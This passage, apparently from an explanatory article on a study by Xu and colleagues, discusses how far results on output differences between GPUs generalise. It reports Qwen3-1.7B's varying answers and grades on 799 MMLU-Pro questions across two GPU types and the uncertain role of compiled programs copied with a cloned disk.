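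Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to one model and two GPUs of one architecture. A different model could be much less stable. When they compared the original Qwen3-1.7B's results on the same two GPU types, 20.3 percent of its answers and 7.8 percent of its grades on the 799 MMLU-Pro questions differed. Its accuracy was 38.4 percent in one run and 39.2 percent in the other, so about 62 changed grades produced a net difference of six correct answers.

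GPUs of different architectures could also differ more than these two, because their matrix units can round sums differently, as Khattak and Mikaitis found. A comparison within one architecture can't show how often that would change an answer.

The cause is uncertain even for these two GPUs. After a shutdown, the researchers moved to another RTX PRO 6000 and repeated 900 calls for each of three models, including this one. Every token matched, so the individual card made no difference. But in a later check, the original Qwen3-1.7B gave different outputs for identical requests depending on where the server's saved compiled programs had come from. Moving to the other card involved cloning the disk, which may have copied those programs too, so the matching outputs don't rule out that some of the 58 percent came from differently compiled programs instead of the GPU itself.
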